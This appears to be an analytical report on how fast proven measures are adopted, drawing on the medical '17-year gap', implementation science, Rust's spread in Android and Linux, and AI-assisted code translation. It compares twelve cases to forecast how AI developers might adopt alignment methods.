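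## The research-to-practice gap in medicine and how it is measured

Hospitals in England and Wales had to start using the surgical checklist 13 months after the evidence for it appeared. For medicine as a whole, the usual claim is that research takes 17 years to reach practice. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) reports that 2,237 articles had cited the source of this figure by April 2025. Of the 135 most recent ones in English, 77 repeated the 17 years, often as a fact about the present. A forecaster should know how the figure was derived before using it as a ready-made adoption lag.

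### How Balas and Boren reached 17 years

The figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), which combines estimates for the successive stages between a finished study and its use on patients. *Diffusion Theory and Knowledge Dissemination, Utilization, and Integration in Public Health* (Green, Ottoson and colleagues, 2009) lists the share of studies lost along the way.

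| Stage | Time | Studies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Finished study to submission | Not counted | 17% |
| Submission to acceptance by a journal | About half a year | 46% |
| Acceptance to publication | About half a year | None listed |
| Publication to indexing in a database | About 0.3 years | 35% |
| Indexing to reviews, guidelines and textbooks | 6 to 13 years | 50% |
| Reviews and textbooks to use on half of patients | 9.3 years | Almost none |

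With the lower figure of 6 years, the times add up to nearly 17. The shares of research that survive each stage multiply to 0.83 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 14.6%, the source of the accompanying claim that only 14% of research benefits patients.

The 14% is the weaker of the two numbers because it counts studies rather than treatments. Journals rejected the 46% mostly over sample size, statistical power and design, and patients lose little when a badly designed trial never reaches their doctor. Green and colleagues worry more about the 17% that researchers never submit. Researchers usually hold these studies back because the result was negative, but doctors would like to know where a treatment failed.

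The chain also combines studies from unrelated fields. One examined research on the reproductive hazards of cocaine, and another looked at the retrieval of trials on liver disease. The figure of 6 to 13 years came from heart attack treatments alone.

For the last stage, Balas and Boren divided the current rate of use of each of nine procedures by the years since its landmark trial. Use had risen by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it takes 15.6 years to get from zero to 50%. They subtracted the 6.3 years that evidence takes to reach textbooks, which left 9.3 years. "Reaching practice" therefore means that half of the patients who should get a procedure are getting it.

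| Procedure | Landmark trial | Use (year of source) | Points per year | Years to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Beta-blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
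| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |
| Test for hidden blood in stool | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |

Dating each rate by the report it came from gives the last two columns and reproduces the 3.2-point average. The individual lags run from 8 to 45 years. Their mean is 20 years rather than 15.6, because averaging speeds gives the fast procedures more weight than averaging times does. The method assumes that nobody used a procedure before its trial and that use then rose in a straight line. Since adoption usually starts slowly, the 45 years for clot-dissolving drugs is probably too long.

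### Three estimates of 17 years

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research. Hardly any two measured the same interval, and only one followed the research all the way into use. Three estimates nevertheless came to 17 years:

- Balas and Boren measured from a study's submission to its use on half of patients.
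- Grant and colleagues worked backwards from advances in the care of newborns through four generations of cited papers. That took between 13 and 21 years, and 17 for three of the five advances.
- Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market, which says nothing about how many doctors then prescribe it.

The average lags may agree partly because long lags are hard to measure. Citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, and Morris and colleagues suspect that this pushes averages towards the same value.

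They also argue that Balas and Boren should have reported a range of 17 to 23 years, since evidence can take 13 years to reach textbooks instead of 6. This correction seems mistaken, because the 9.3 years for the final stage was what remained of the total after subtracting the earlier stages. A longer wait for textbooks therefore shortens the final stage and leaves the total at about 17 years.

Other estimates rely heavily on assumptions. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* calculated a 15-year lag by adding the average age of papers cited in clinical guidelines, 8 years, to roughly 7 years for the periods before publication and after the guideline. Such choices affect decisions because the estimated return on research depends on the lag. Morris and colleagues cite a calculation in which the health gains from British cardiovascular research returned 9% a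 year with a 17-year lag, 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

### Cancer control, and what can be kept

Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, measured the time from landmark study to 50% uptake for five cancer prevention and screening practices in the United States. Mammography took 21 years and colorectal screening took 15. Vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, took 14, as did adding an HPV test to the cervical smear. Doctors' advice to stop smoking took at most 13, because the first survey, in 1992, already found 51.2% uptake. That was four years before the first guideline recommended it.

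Khan and colleagues measured an average lag of about 15 years from publication, which they describe as a marginal improvement on 17. But Balas and Boren's figure from publication is 15.6 years, so there is almost no improvement.

The choice of landmark publication affects the measured lag more than that difference does. For mammography, Khan and colleagues counted from a 1971 report on a New York trial, while Balas and Boren counted from a 1982 report on the same trial. Mammography use passed 50% in 1992, so the lag is 21 years from the first report or 10 from the second.

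The lag is known only to an order of magnitude. An ordinary preventive service in American medicine takes roughly 10 to 20 years from publication to reach half of the people who should get it, and individual cases fall well outside that range. Reaching half of those people, like seat belt use, depends on many individuals, so this lag is a poor guide to how soon a frontier developer will adopt an alignment method.

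### Implementation science

Implementation science is the study of how to get proven measures into routine use. It is based on separating two possible reasons for disappointing results, that the measure may not work or that people may not have carried it out. The Ontario checklist study could not distinguish between the two.

In 2011 Enola Proctor and colleagues proposed eight outcomes for judging the carrying-out on its own, which *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* defines. In plain words, they are:

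| Outcome | Question |
|---|---|
| Acceptability | Do the people involved find the measure agreeable? |
| Adoption | Have they decided to use it, or started to? |
| Appropriateness | Does it suit this setting and this problem? |
| Feasibility | Can staff actually do it here? |
| Fidelity | Do they do it as designed? |
| Implementation cost | What does putting it into use cost? |
| Penetration | What share of the eligible people get it? |
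| Sustainability | Is it still in use later? |

Researchers measure some implementation outcomes far more often than others. *Strategies to improve implementation of cascade testing in hereditary cancer syndromes* reviewed 27 studies of programmes that offer genetic tests to the relatives of people with an inherited cancer risk. Of these studies, 21 measured feasibility and one measured fidelity.

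Green and colleagues point out that researchers usually test measures in tightly controlled settings, so a clinic with different patients may have good reason to adapt a measure instead of aiming for high fidelity. It is hard to know which parts are safe to change.

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, published in 2009, merges overlapping ideas from 19 existing theories into a checklist of factors that can help or block the adoption of a new practice. *Implementation science in nutrition practice* describes its five headings: the innovation, the outer setting (such as payment rules and regulators), the inner setting (the hospital or clinic), the individuals involved, and the process of introducing the practice. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues revised it in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (2022) after surveying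 researchers who had used it. The framework helps people identify barriers to adoption but does not estimate its probability or date.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

In a 1982 trial, 3,837 heart attack survivors received either a placebo or propranolol, a beta-blocker, which is a type of drug that slows the heart. Over about two years, 7.2% of the propranolol group died, compared with 9.8% of the placebo group. Doctors already knew the drug and it was cheap, yet in the 1997 figures, 15 years later, 38% of eligible patients in American health plans were still not receiving beta-blockers.

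The framework came too late for this case, but its headings show where to look. The innovation was sound, and cost was a minor issue. The trouble lay largely with individuals. Gottlieb, McCarter and Vogel, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1998, examined the records of about 200,000 Medicare patients and found that doctors prescribed beta-blockers less often to the very old and to patients with weak hearts or lung disease. Doctors had learned that the drugs could make heart failure and breathing problems worse. In the records, though, patients with these conditions who received beta-blockers also died less often than similar patients who did not. (Doctors may have picked the healthier ones, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.)

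The choice of strategy depends partly on what keeps doctors from adopting a practice. A reminder helps a doctor who forgets, and a performance report helps one who does not realise that colleagues do better. A doctor who thinks a drug is dangerous needs to be persuaded, preferably by someone they trust.

Soumerai and colleagues tested that idea in 37 Minnesota hospitals (JAMA, 1998). They surveyed staff to find the doctors whose judgement others relied on. In 20 randomly chosen hospitals, these opinion leaders went over the evidence with their colleagues, compared the hospital's performance with that of others, and helped to rewrite its protocols. The other 17 got feedback by mail. In the typical hospital with opinion leaders, beta-blocker use among eligible elderly patients rose by 31 percentage points from 49%, compared with 18 points from 60% in the typical hospital that got mailed feedback.

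The group with opinion leaders improved by 13 points more, but both groups finished at about 80%, so some of the difference may reflect its lower starting point. In 2007, a quarter of a century after the trial, the organisation that rates American health plans retired its beta-blocker measure because nearly all eligible patients were receiving the drugs.

### Effect sizes

Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has reviewed all three strategies. Ivers and colleagues (2012) covered audit and feedback, in which someone measures what clinicians do and shows them the results. Shojania and colleagues (2009) covered on-screen computer reminders, and Flodgren and colleagues (2019) covered local opinion leaders.

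| Strategy | Trials in the review | Median gain in recommended practice | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | 140 | 4.3 points | 0.5 to 16 |
| On-screen reminders | 28 | 4.2 points | 0.8 to 18.8 |
| Local opinion leaders | 24 | 10.8 points | 3.5 to 14.6 |

The strategies faced different problems in different trials, so the table does not allow a fair comparison between them. Reminders did better in an analysis of 33 preventive care studies that Balas and Boren cite. Prompting doctors raised performance by 13.1 points overall, with gains ranging from 5.8 points for cervical smears to 18.3 for flu vaccination. The gain may have been largest for flu vaccination because a flu jab is quick to give once somebody remembers it.

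At Balas and Boren's average pace of 3.2 points a year, a gain of 4.3 points equals about 16 months of ordinary diffusion, and a gain of 10.8 points equals a little over three years. These gains are useful but too small to shorten a 17-year lag to two years.

### Stopping a harmful practice

De-implementation means ending a practice that is useless, harmful or out of date. It can take longer than adoption because practitioners believe the practice works. According to a study that Morris and colleagues cite, doctors used lidocaine for 25 years to prevent dangerous heart rhythms after heart attacks without evidence that it was effective. They could see on a monitor that it calmed the heartbeat, but not whether more patients survived.

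Money can also keep a practice going. *So what?* (Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues, 2025) describes how countries began regulating lead in petrol in the 1970s, but the last ones finished removing it in 2021, after decades of political and industry resistance.

Doctors abandon some practices quickly. In July 2002 an American trial reported that a common hormone therapy for women after menopause did more harm than good. Within a year, the annual rate of hormone therapy prescriptions fell from about 90 million to about 57 million. The trial was large, the harm included breast cancer, and newspapers covered it heavily, so patients asked to stop. Lidocaine received no such publicity, but its use in the Minnesota hospitals still fell by about half in both groups during the trial there.

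An alignment method can also require this kind of change, for example if a developer has to drop a training step that makes a model's written reasoning less readable. A forecaster should then ask how the step benefits the company, because somebody there will probably defend it.

### More frameworks than speed

Brownson and colleagues acknowledge that few of the more than 100 implementation frameworks in use deal explicitly with effects beyond the usual study results. *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* exists partly because the framework's developers kept seeing researchers misuse it. Thomson and colleagues, who work in the field, ask whether the field is closing the gap or "simply reinscribing it". The near-identical average lags of 15.6 and 15.4 years, two decades apart, give the question some force.

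One reply is that those averages are a poor test of implementation science. Three of the five cancer measures predate the field, and the US National Institutes of Health spent only about 1.75% of its 2023 budget on it. Thomson and colleagues add that nobody has established how fast adoption should be. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors quickly adopted ivermectin, which did not work against the disease.

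Rapid HIV treatment is an example of fast adoption in medicine. Clinics once made people with HIV wait through weeks of counselling and tests before treatment. Studies published in 2015 and 2016 showed that patients did well if they started at once, and showed how clinics could reorganise to allow it. The WHO recommended rapid treatment in July 2017. By 2018 most patients in the hardest-hit parts of Africa were starting within days of diagnosis, often on the same day.

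The HIV response had advantages that most health measures lack, including an urgent epidemic, an effective drug that clinics already stocked, and a global body whose advice governments followed. Brownson and colleagues concede that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to credit a result like this to implementation science alone.

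## Memory-safe programming languages and the weight of existing code

Software developers cannot drop old code as easily as doctors can stop prescribing an old drug, because new code has to work with it. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones, is still written almost entirely in C, a language from the early 1970s that allows dangerous mistakes called memory errors. Memory-safe languages, which prevent most of these errors, have existed for over 60 years. Kernel developers now accept one of them, Rust, but it makes up only 0.39% of the kernel's lines, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

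### How a memory error works

On November 2, 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. It spread partly by exploiting fingerd, a small C program that told people who was logged in to a machine.

1. fingerd set aside 512 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for each incoming request.
2. The worm sent 536 bytes.
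3. C does not check lengths by itself, so fingerd wrote the extra 24 bytes into the memory just past the buffer.
4. That memory held the address of the instructions the computer would run next. The worm replaced it with the address of its own instructions, which it had put in the request.
5. The computer ran them, which gave the worm control of the machine.

A program written in a memory-safe language checks each position against the buffer's length before writing. Such a version of fingerd would have stopped with an error at byte 513, so the worm could have crashed it but not taken over the machine.

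Another common error is using memory after the program has freed it, when it may already hold something else. Java prevents this with a garbage collector, a background process that frees memory only when nothing refers to it. Rust gives every piece of data a single owner and frees the memory when the owner goes away. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, rejects code that could use the data afterwards.

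### Why C and C++ lasted

A garbage collector uses extra memory and can pause a program at awkward moments. That hardly matters for most websites, but it matters for an operating system or a phone's modem. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) treats Java and Kotlin, which are garbage-collected, as complements to C and C++ because they do not offer the same low-level control.

Speed only partly explains the slow adoption of memory-safe languages. Ada, which dates from the early 1980s, checks buffer lengths and does not need a garbage collector. The US Department of Defense required it for its own software for several years, then dropped the requirement in 1997. When Google turned on similar checks in the C++ code behind its online services, the code slowed by only about 0.3% on average.

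Existing code was probably a bigger obstacle. Google's work on the Pixel 10 phone shows how much trouble one small replacement can cause. The modem's firmware, its built-in software, is tens of megabytes of mostly unsafe code, and Google's own researchers had broken into Pixel modems over the internet. Google (2026) replaced one risky component, which reads the replies that turn internet names into addresses, with a free Rust library. The engineers had to change the library to run without an operating system and adapt their build tools to the more than 30 other packages it relied on. The phone then slowed down and used more power because the Rust package had accidentally displaced the modem's own fast routines for copying memory. Once the engineers found the cause, they fixed it with a one-line script.

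Skills also affect adoption. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in 2026 that he still finds C "a much simpler tool", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on Rust, C, Bugs, and AI Patch-Checking Tools* (2026).

### From the worm to 2026

Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, began Rust as a personal project in 2006, and version 1.0 came out in May 2015. It was about as fast as C, with good tools and no garbage collector. The best-known evidence of how much it was needed appeared later. In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors, and in 2020 Google found the same share among serious flaws in its Chrome browser.

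The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022, and the White House followed in February 2024. Federal guidance then asked software makers to publish a memory-safety plan by January 1, 2026. The guidance has no legal force, although Curtail, a software vendor, notes that such guidance tends to become mandatory for companies that sell to the government.

| Adopter | State in late 2026 |
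|---|---|
| Microsoft | Has moved small parts of Windows to Rust since 2023, with no plan for a full rewrite |
| Google | Writes about as much new Android code in Rust as in C++; Chrome reads some images, fonts and data with Rust |
| Ubuntu, a version of Linux | Runs all of its basic commands, such as copying and deleting files, on Rust |
| Linux kernel | Accepts Rust permanently; almost all existing code is still C |

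Linux kernel developers accepted Rust in December 2022 as an experiment they could reverse. Three years later they declared it a success, at a meeting described in LWN's *Leading items*. The amount of Rust code in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year, and the head of the graphics section said the section was about a year away from refusing new drivers (the code that operates particular devices) written in C. The patch that ended the experiment, *rust* (Ojeda, 2025), noted that Rust was already running in the kernels of millions of Android devices. Version 7.0 dropped the "experimental" label in April 2026.

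The 0.39% figure makes adoption look slower than it is because, as with safety features in cars, Rust's share of all kernel code rises far more slowly than its share of new code. But the figure includes code copied in from outside the project. Kernel developers have written about 56,000 lines of Rust themselves, in a kernel of 31 million lines.

### Android's new code

Google began to support Rust in Android in 2021. Its developers increasingly used Rust for new components that would otherwise have been in C++, and they rewrote very little existing code.

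| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android's security flaws | Rust in Android |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | None |
| 2022 | 35% | 21% of new low-level code, 1.5 million lines in total |
| 2024 | 24% | Net growth about equal to that of C++ |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Net growth slightly ahead of C++, about 5 million lines in total |

The Rust figures for 2022 come from Google (2022), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Vander Stoep. The last two rows compare the languages by lines added minus lines deleted, so deleting old C++ makes Rust look further ahead.

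The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their falling share cannot be explained only by Google finding more flaws of other kinds.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on one flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. The comparison is somewhat unfair because researchers have had much longer to search the C++ code. Still, at the C++ rate, the Rust code would contain about 5,000 flaws, and researchers would have found 50 by now even if they had caught only 1% of them.

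Android's developers also worked faster in Rust. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same engineers work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but tasks were not assigned at random, and developers may have used Rust for the cleaner ones. If the gain is real, Rust is the kind of preventive measure that should spread quickly, because its users notice a benefit every week.

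### Why old code gets safer

Memory flaws in Android fell while most of its old C and C++ stayed in place. Google says this happened because flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code. As people use code, they find and fix its flaws, so fewer remain as it ages. In 2024 Google's engineers estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

If the decline is exponential, the density of flaws at age t is:

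D(t) = D₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Here D₀ is the density of flaws in new code and τ is the average time a flaw survives. A 3.4-fold drop in five years gives τ = 5/ln 3.4, or 4.1 years, which means half of the flaws are gone after 2.8 years. With a 7.4-fold drop over the same five years, half are gone after 1.7 years.

The argument for starting with new code is that writing a new line in Rust instead of C++ prevents 3.4 to 7.4 times as many flaws as translating a five-year-old line, and someone has to write the new line anyway.

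The formula predicts that if Google had added no unsafe code after 2019, Android's memory flaws would have fallen from 223 a year to between 30 and 66 by 2024. The actual number was under 50, even though Google kept adding C++ throughout, and far more of it than Rust until 2023, so the switch to Rust alone can't explain such a fast fall. Other defences probably helped. Android's memory allocator places forbidden zones around large blocks, so that writing past the end crashes the program. This would have made the one Rust flaw impossible to exploit.

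The estimates also include only flaws that somebody has found, so some old code may look safe mainly because few people have searched it. Google (2024) reported that tests written by AI had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. Averages of adoption lags have the same problem when they leave out unfinished cases.

### AI finds more flaws in old code

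AI tools made it much easier to search old code for flaws in 2026. Developers used to fix roughly 500 security flaws in each Linux kernel release. That number passed 1,000 in version 7.0 and 1,500 in version 7.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Many of the reports concern obscure drivers, and some are wrong. The maintainer of the networking code estimated that between a third and a half of one cycle's 648 patches were low-priority fixes and clean-ups prompted by AI, and called his team "completely overwhelmed".

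This could push developers towards Rust, since each C mistake now takes up more of their time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux and is the best-known advocate of this view, said at a conference in May that a proposed Rust feature for handling untrusted data could eliminate about 80% of the kernel's security flaws (It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026)). But he does not want to rewrite the kernel, so for many years the 80% reduction could apply only to new drivers and subsystems.

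Torvalds is less impressed, saying that Rust fixes "a few easy bugs" and does nothing about errors of logic. Both men may be right, because Kroah-Hartman is counting all flaws, most of which are small C mistakes, while several of the recent flaws that made headlines were logic errors.

If AI finds and fixes old flaws faster, old C code matures faster, which weakens the case for replacing it.

### Translating old code with AI

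AI may also make it cheap to replace old code. The largest public example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its code was in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves the programmer to manage memory. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used an unreleased Claude model to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. He describes the steps in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026):

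1. Sumner and the model spent about three hours writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust.
2. AI agents worked out how long every piece of data needs to stay in memory.
3. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated the other 1,445. Two more agents reviewed each translation, with instructions to find faults.
4. Agents fixed errors until the program compiled and passed Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks.

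Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers about a year, and that the team would never have done it. Microsoft took about six months to move 154,000 lines of its text-drawing code from C++ to Rust. Bun's agents did about as much work each day as Microsoft did in two months.

The translation introduced 19 known new bugs, all since fixed, while the new version fixed 128 old ones. Rust limited the harm from one of the 19, an old mistake carried over from the Zig version that could write one item past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version had no length checks and could corrupt memory, but the Rust version stopped with an error. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so Sumner has an interest in a good result. By July, however, Willison (2026) had found the new version in use inside Claude Code, a coding tool that runs on millions of devices.

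At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, translating the 31 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost roughly $10 million. That is a small sum for the companies that depend on Linux, but it leaves out testing, which is the hard part. Bun had an excellent set of tests that worked whatever language it was written in, while testing a kernel driver often requires the device it operates. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants to translate 100 million lines of critical code, argues that human review now takes longer than translation. It also doubts that the market will pay for the work, because widely used libraries have very little money for security.

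Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, in Rust. To check such a translation, engineers can feed the same random files to both versions and compare the outputs, a technique called differential fuzzing. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version was as fast as the original, but the translation still needed human oversight.

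Older models did worse. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on translating 2,653 C programs into Rust. The best, GPT-4o, translated 54% correctly, or 80% when it could retry after errors. Some kinds of security flaw remained in the Rust versions.

### What a safe language leaves unsafe

Rust lets programmers mark a section of code as "unsafe" when it has to do something the compiler cannot check, such as call a C library or control hardware. Such sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code and about 4% of Bun's.

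Logic errors are a bigger problem. When Ubuntu replaced its basic commands with Rust versions, an outside audit found 113 issues, 44 of which became official security advisories. None was a memory error. But the new command for deleting files could bypass the safeguard against wiping the whole system, and a mistyped command for stopping one program could stop all of them. The rewrite lost some of the fixes that the C versions had accumulated over decades. Ubuntu kept the old commands for copying, moving and deleting files in its April 2026 release because the Rust versions still had eight open bugs.

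Other audits also find flaws in Rust code. Openwall (2026) published results from an AI-assisted search that confirmed 63, including six in OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

Rust's supporters sometimes cite a comparison from December 2025, when the Linux kernel recorded its first security flaw in Rust code. LWN (2025) quotes Kroah-Hartman's remark that 159 flaws in the C code were announced the same day. This proves very little, because Rust makes up only 0.39% of the kernel. If Rust and C had equally many flaws per line, we would expect about 0.6 of the 160 flaws to be in Rust. The kind of flaw is more informative, because the Rust one could only crash the system, not let an attacker exploit corrupted memory.

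### Methods that need a new foundation

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Rust 1.0 (2015) | 27 |
| Rust 1.0 (2015) | Android supports Rust (2021) | 6 |
| Android supports Rust (2021) | New Rust about equals new C++ in Android (2024) | 3 |
| Rust 1.0 (2015) | Linux accepts Rust permanently (2026) | 11 |

The 27 years were mostly a wait for a language that was safe, as fast as C and pleasant enough to use. Requiring Ada did not fully make up for the lack of such a language. Once Rust existed, Google, one of the world's richest software companies, still took nine years to write as much new Android code in it as in C++, and Google moved faster than most.

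But Google got most of the benefit without replacing its old code. Similarly, some alignment methods can go into the next model without changes to the rest of a company's system. Alignment pretraining is one, since it changes only the training text. Developers can make such changes centrally.

Other methods would need a new foundation, such as a kind of model whose inner workings people can read directly. Developers are unlikely to switch until such a model is about as capable as the ordinary kind, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of that separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a readable model has a 30% chance of catching up by the end of 2030, and that a given company has a 40% chance of adopting it by then if it does. The chance of adoption is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. A method that fits into existing training and is otherwise equally attractive would have a 40% chance.

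AI translation could make the adoption lag for a new foundation much shorter than it was for Rust. If agents can translate half a million lines of code in 11 days, a company's existing training code is a weaker reason to delay. But faster translation would not make a less capable model competitive, so in this example it could raise the 40% but not the 30%.

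## Which factors predicted speed across the cases

Some of the safety measures and medical practices in the earlier cases reached most of their possible users within about ten years. These tended to fit existing work and to give users a benefit they could see quickly. They also tended to have a profession's backing or to need the agreement of only a few people. Low cost and legal mandates were almost as common among the slow cases as among the fast ones. Twelve cases are too few to settle much, but larger studies of innovation support part of this pattern.

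### Twelve cases side by side

| Measure | Convincing proof | First serious adopter | Majority | Near-universal use | What began the steep part | Did use keep its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt, installed in US cars | 1967 | Volvo, 1959 | 1974 | 1974 | Federal rule | Yes, if people wear it |
| Seat belt, worn in the US | 1967 | New York, 1984 (first state law) | 1991 | 2016 | State laws | Yes, but people in fatal crashes wear it least |
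| TCAS II | 1988 | Piedmont, 1987 | By 1993 | 1993 | Cerritos collision and 1987 law | Yes |
| Crew resource management | None for accidents | United, 1981 | By 1994 | 1998 | Voluntary FAA program, then a rule | Partly; attitudes faded |
| Hand cleaning | 1847 | Vienna clinic, 1847 | 1880s | Never | Surgeons' antisepsis | Only when staff do it |
| Central-line checklist | 2006 | Michigan, 2004 | 2009–11 (England) | 2011 (England) | Hospital and national programmes | Yes in Michigan, little in England |
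| Surgical checklist, England and Wales | 2009 | Eight trial hospitals, 2008 | By 2010 | 2010 | Government order | Mixed results in later studies |
| Rust in new Android code | 2015 | Google, 2021 | About 2024 | Not yet | Google's own support | Yes |
| Ether | 1846 | Massachusetts General, 1846 | By 1853 | 1853 | Surgeons' reports | Yes |
| Antisepsis | 1867 | Lister, 1867 | About 1890 | No clear date | No single trigger | No figures |
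| Pulse oximeter | None for deaths | US operating rooms, 1983 | By 1990 | 1990 | Professional standard, insurers | Catches low oxygen, but no proven fall in deaths |
| Beta-blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | No clear first | Mid-1990s | 2007 | No single trigger | Yes |

Many of these dates are approximate. For TCAS II, crew resource management, the surgical checklist and the pulse oximeter, the date of near-universal use is when a requirement took effect, and actual use may have come later. Nobody ran a trial of Rust before companies used it, so its lag is measured from the first stable version.

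### Scoring the predictors

In the table below, a measure counts as fast if most possible adopters were using it within ten years of convincing proof. Where proof never came, the clock starts with the first serious adopter. A score of 1 means that the factor favoured adoption, ½ that it partly did, and 0 that it did not. The column headings stand for:

- **Cheap:** low cost in money, time and trouble.
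- **Visible:** the adopter sees a benefit within days or weeks.
- **Own gain:** much of the benefit goes to the adopter.
- **Fit:** the measure suits the way people already work.
- **Few deciders:** a small number of people or companies choose.
- **Ready:** a tested product existed when a disaster happened.
- **Law:** a mandate came before most had adopted.
- **Liability:** lawsuits or insurers pushed adopters.
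- **Norms:** colleagues or professional bodies backed the measure early.

| Measure | Lag in years | Cheap | Visible | Own gain | Fit | Few deciders | Ready | Law | Liability | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Central-line checklist | 3–5 | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TCAS II | Up to 5 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
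| Ether | Up to 7 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pulse oximeter | Up to 7 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-point belt, installed | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust in Android | 9 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| **Fast average** | | **0.64** | **0.57** | **0.50** | **0.64** | **0.57** | **0.14** | **0.43** | **0.14** | **0.57** |
| Beta-blockers | About 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
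| Crew resource management | 13 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Antisepsis | 20–25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seat belt, worn | 24 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand cleaning | At least 33 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Slow average** | | **0.50** | **0.00** | **0.30** | **0.20** | **0.10** | **0.00** | **0.30** | **0.00** | **0.10** |

Visible benefit best separates the fast measures from the slow ones. Five of the seven fast measures had at least some visible benefit, and none of the slow ones did. If visible benefit had nothing to do with speed, all five would fall in the fast group by chance about 2.7% of the time (21 of 792 possible arrangements). But with nine factors to compare, the probability that at least one would separate the groups this well by chance could be as high as 24%.

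Having few decision-makers, professional norms and fit with existing work also separate fast adoptions from slow ones fairly well. Cost, the adopter's own gain and mandates hardly separate them. Having a tested product ready when a disaster happened helped only TCAS II, and liability helped only the pulse oximeter, so the evidence for each of these two factors is a single case.

The weak result for mandates is misleading because governments usually require measures that people are slow to adopt on their own. The surgical checklist and the installed three-point belt were the only fast measures without a visible benefit, and both were compulsory. Mandates may therefore make up for the lack of a visible benefit. Belt wearing is slow by the measure used here, but the rate passed 50% within seven years of the first state law.

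The results also depend on the date from which each lag is counted. Counting from Volvo's first sale of three-point seat belts in 1959 and the first TCAS flights on airliners in 1981–82 would move both measures into the slow group. Visible benefit and norms would then separate the fast and slow groups even better, having few decision-makers would separate them less well, and mandates would be more common among the slow measures.

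### The same measure with different adopters

Comparing one measure in two settings avoids some of these problems, because the measure itself stays the same.

Adoption of seat belts was faster when fewer people had to decide. A few carmakers, under one federal rule, put three-point belts in every new car 17 years before half of American drivers wore them. Rogers's 1983 chapter on attributes similarly reports that American towns added fluoride to their water sooner when a mayor or city manager decided than when residents voted.

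Antisepsis shows the effect of professional leadership. German surgeons took it up sooner than surgeons in Boston did, after a leading colleague had adopted it. Germany differed from Boston in other ways too, so leadership explains only part of the gap.

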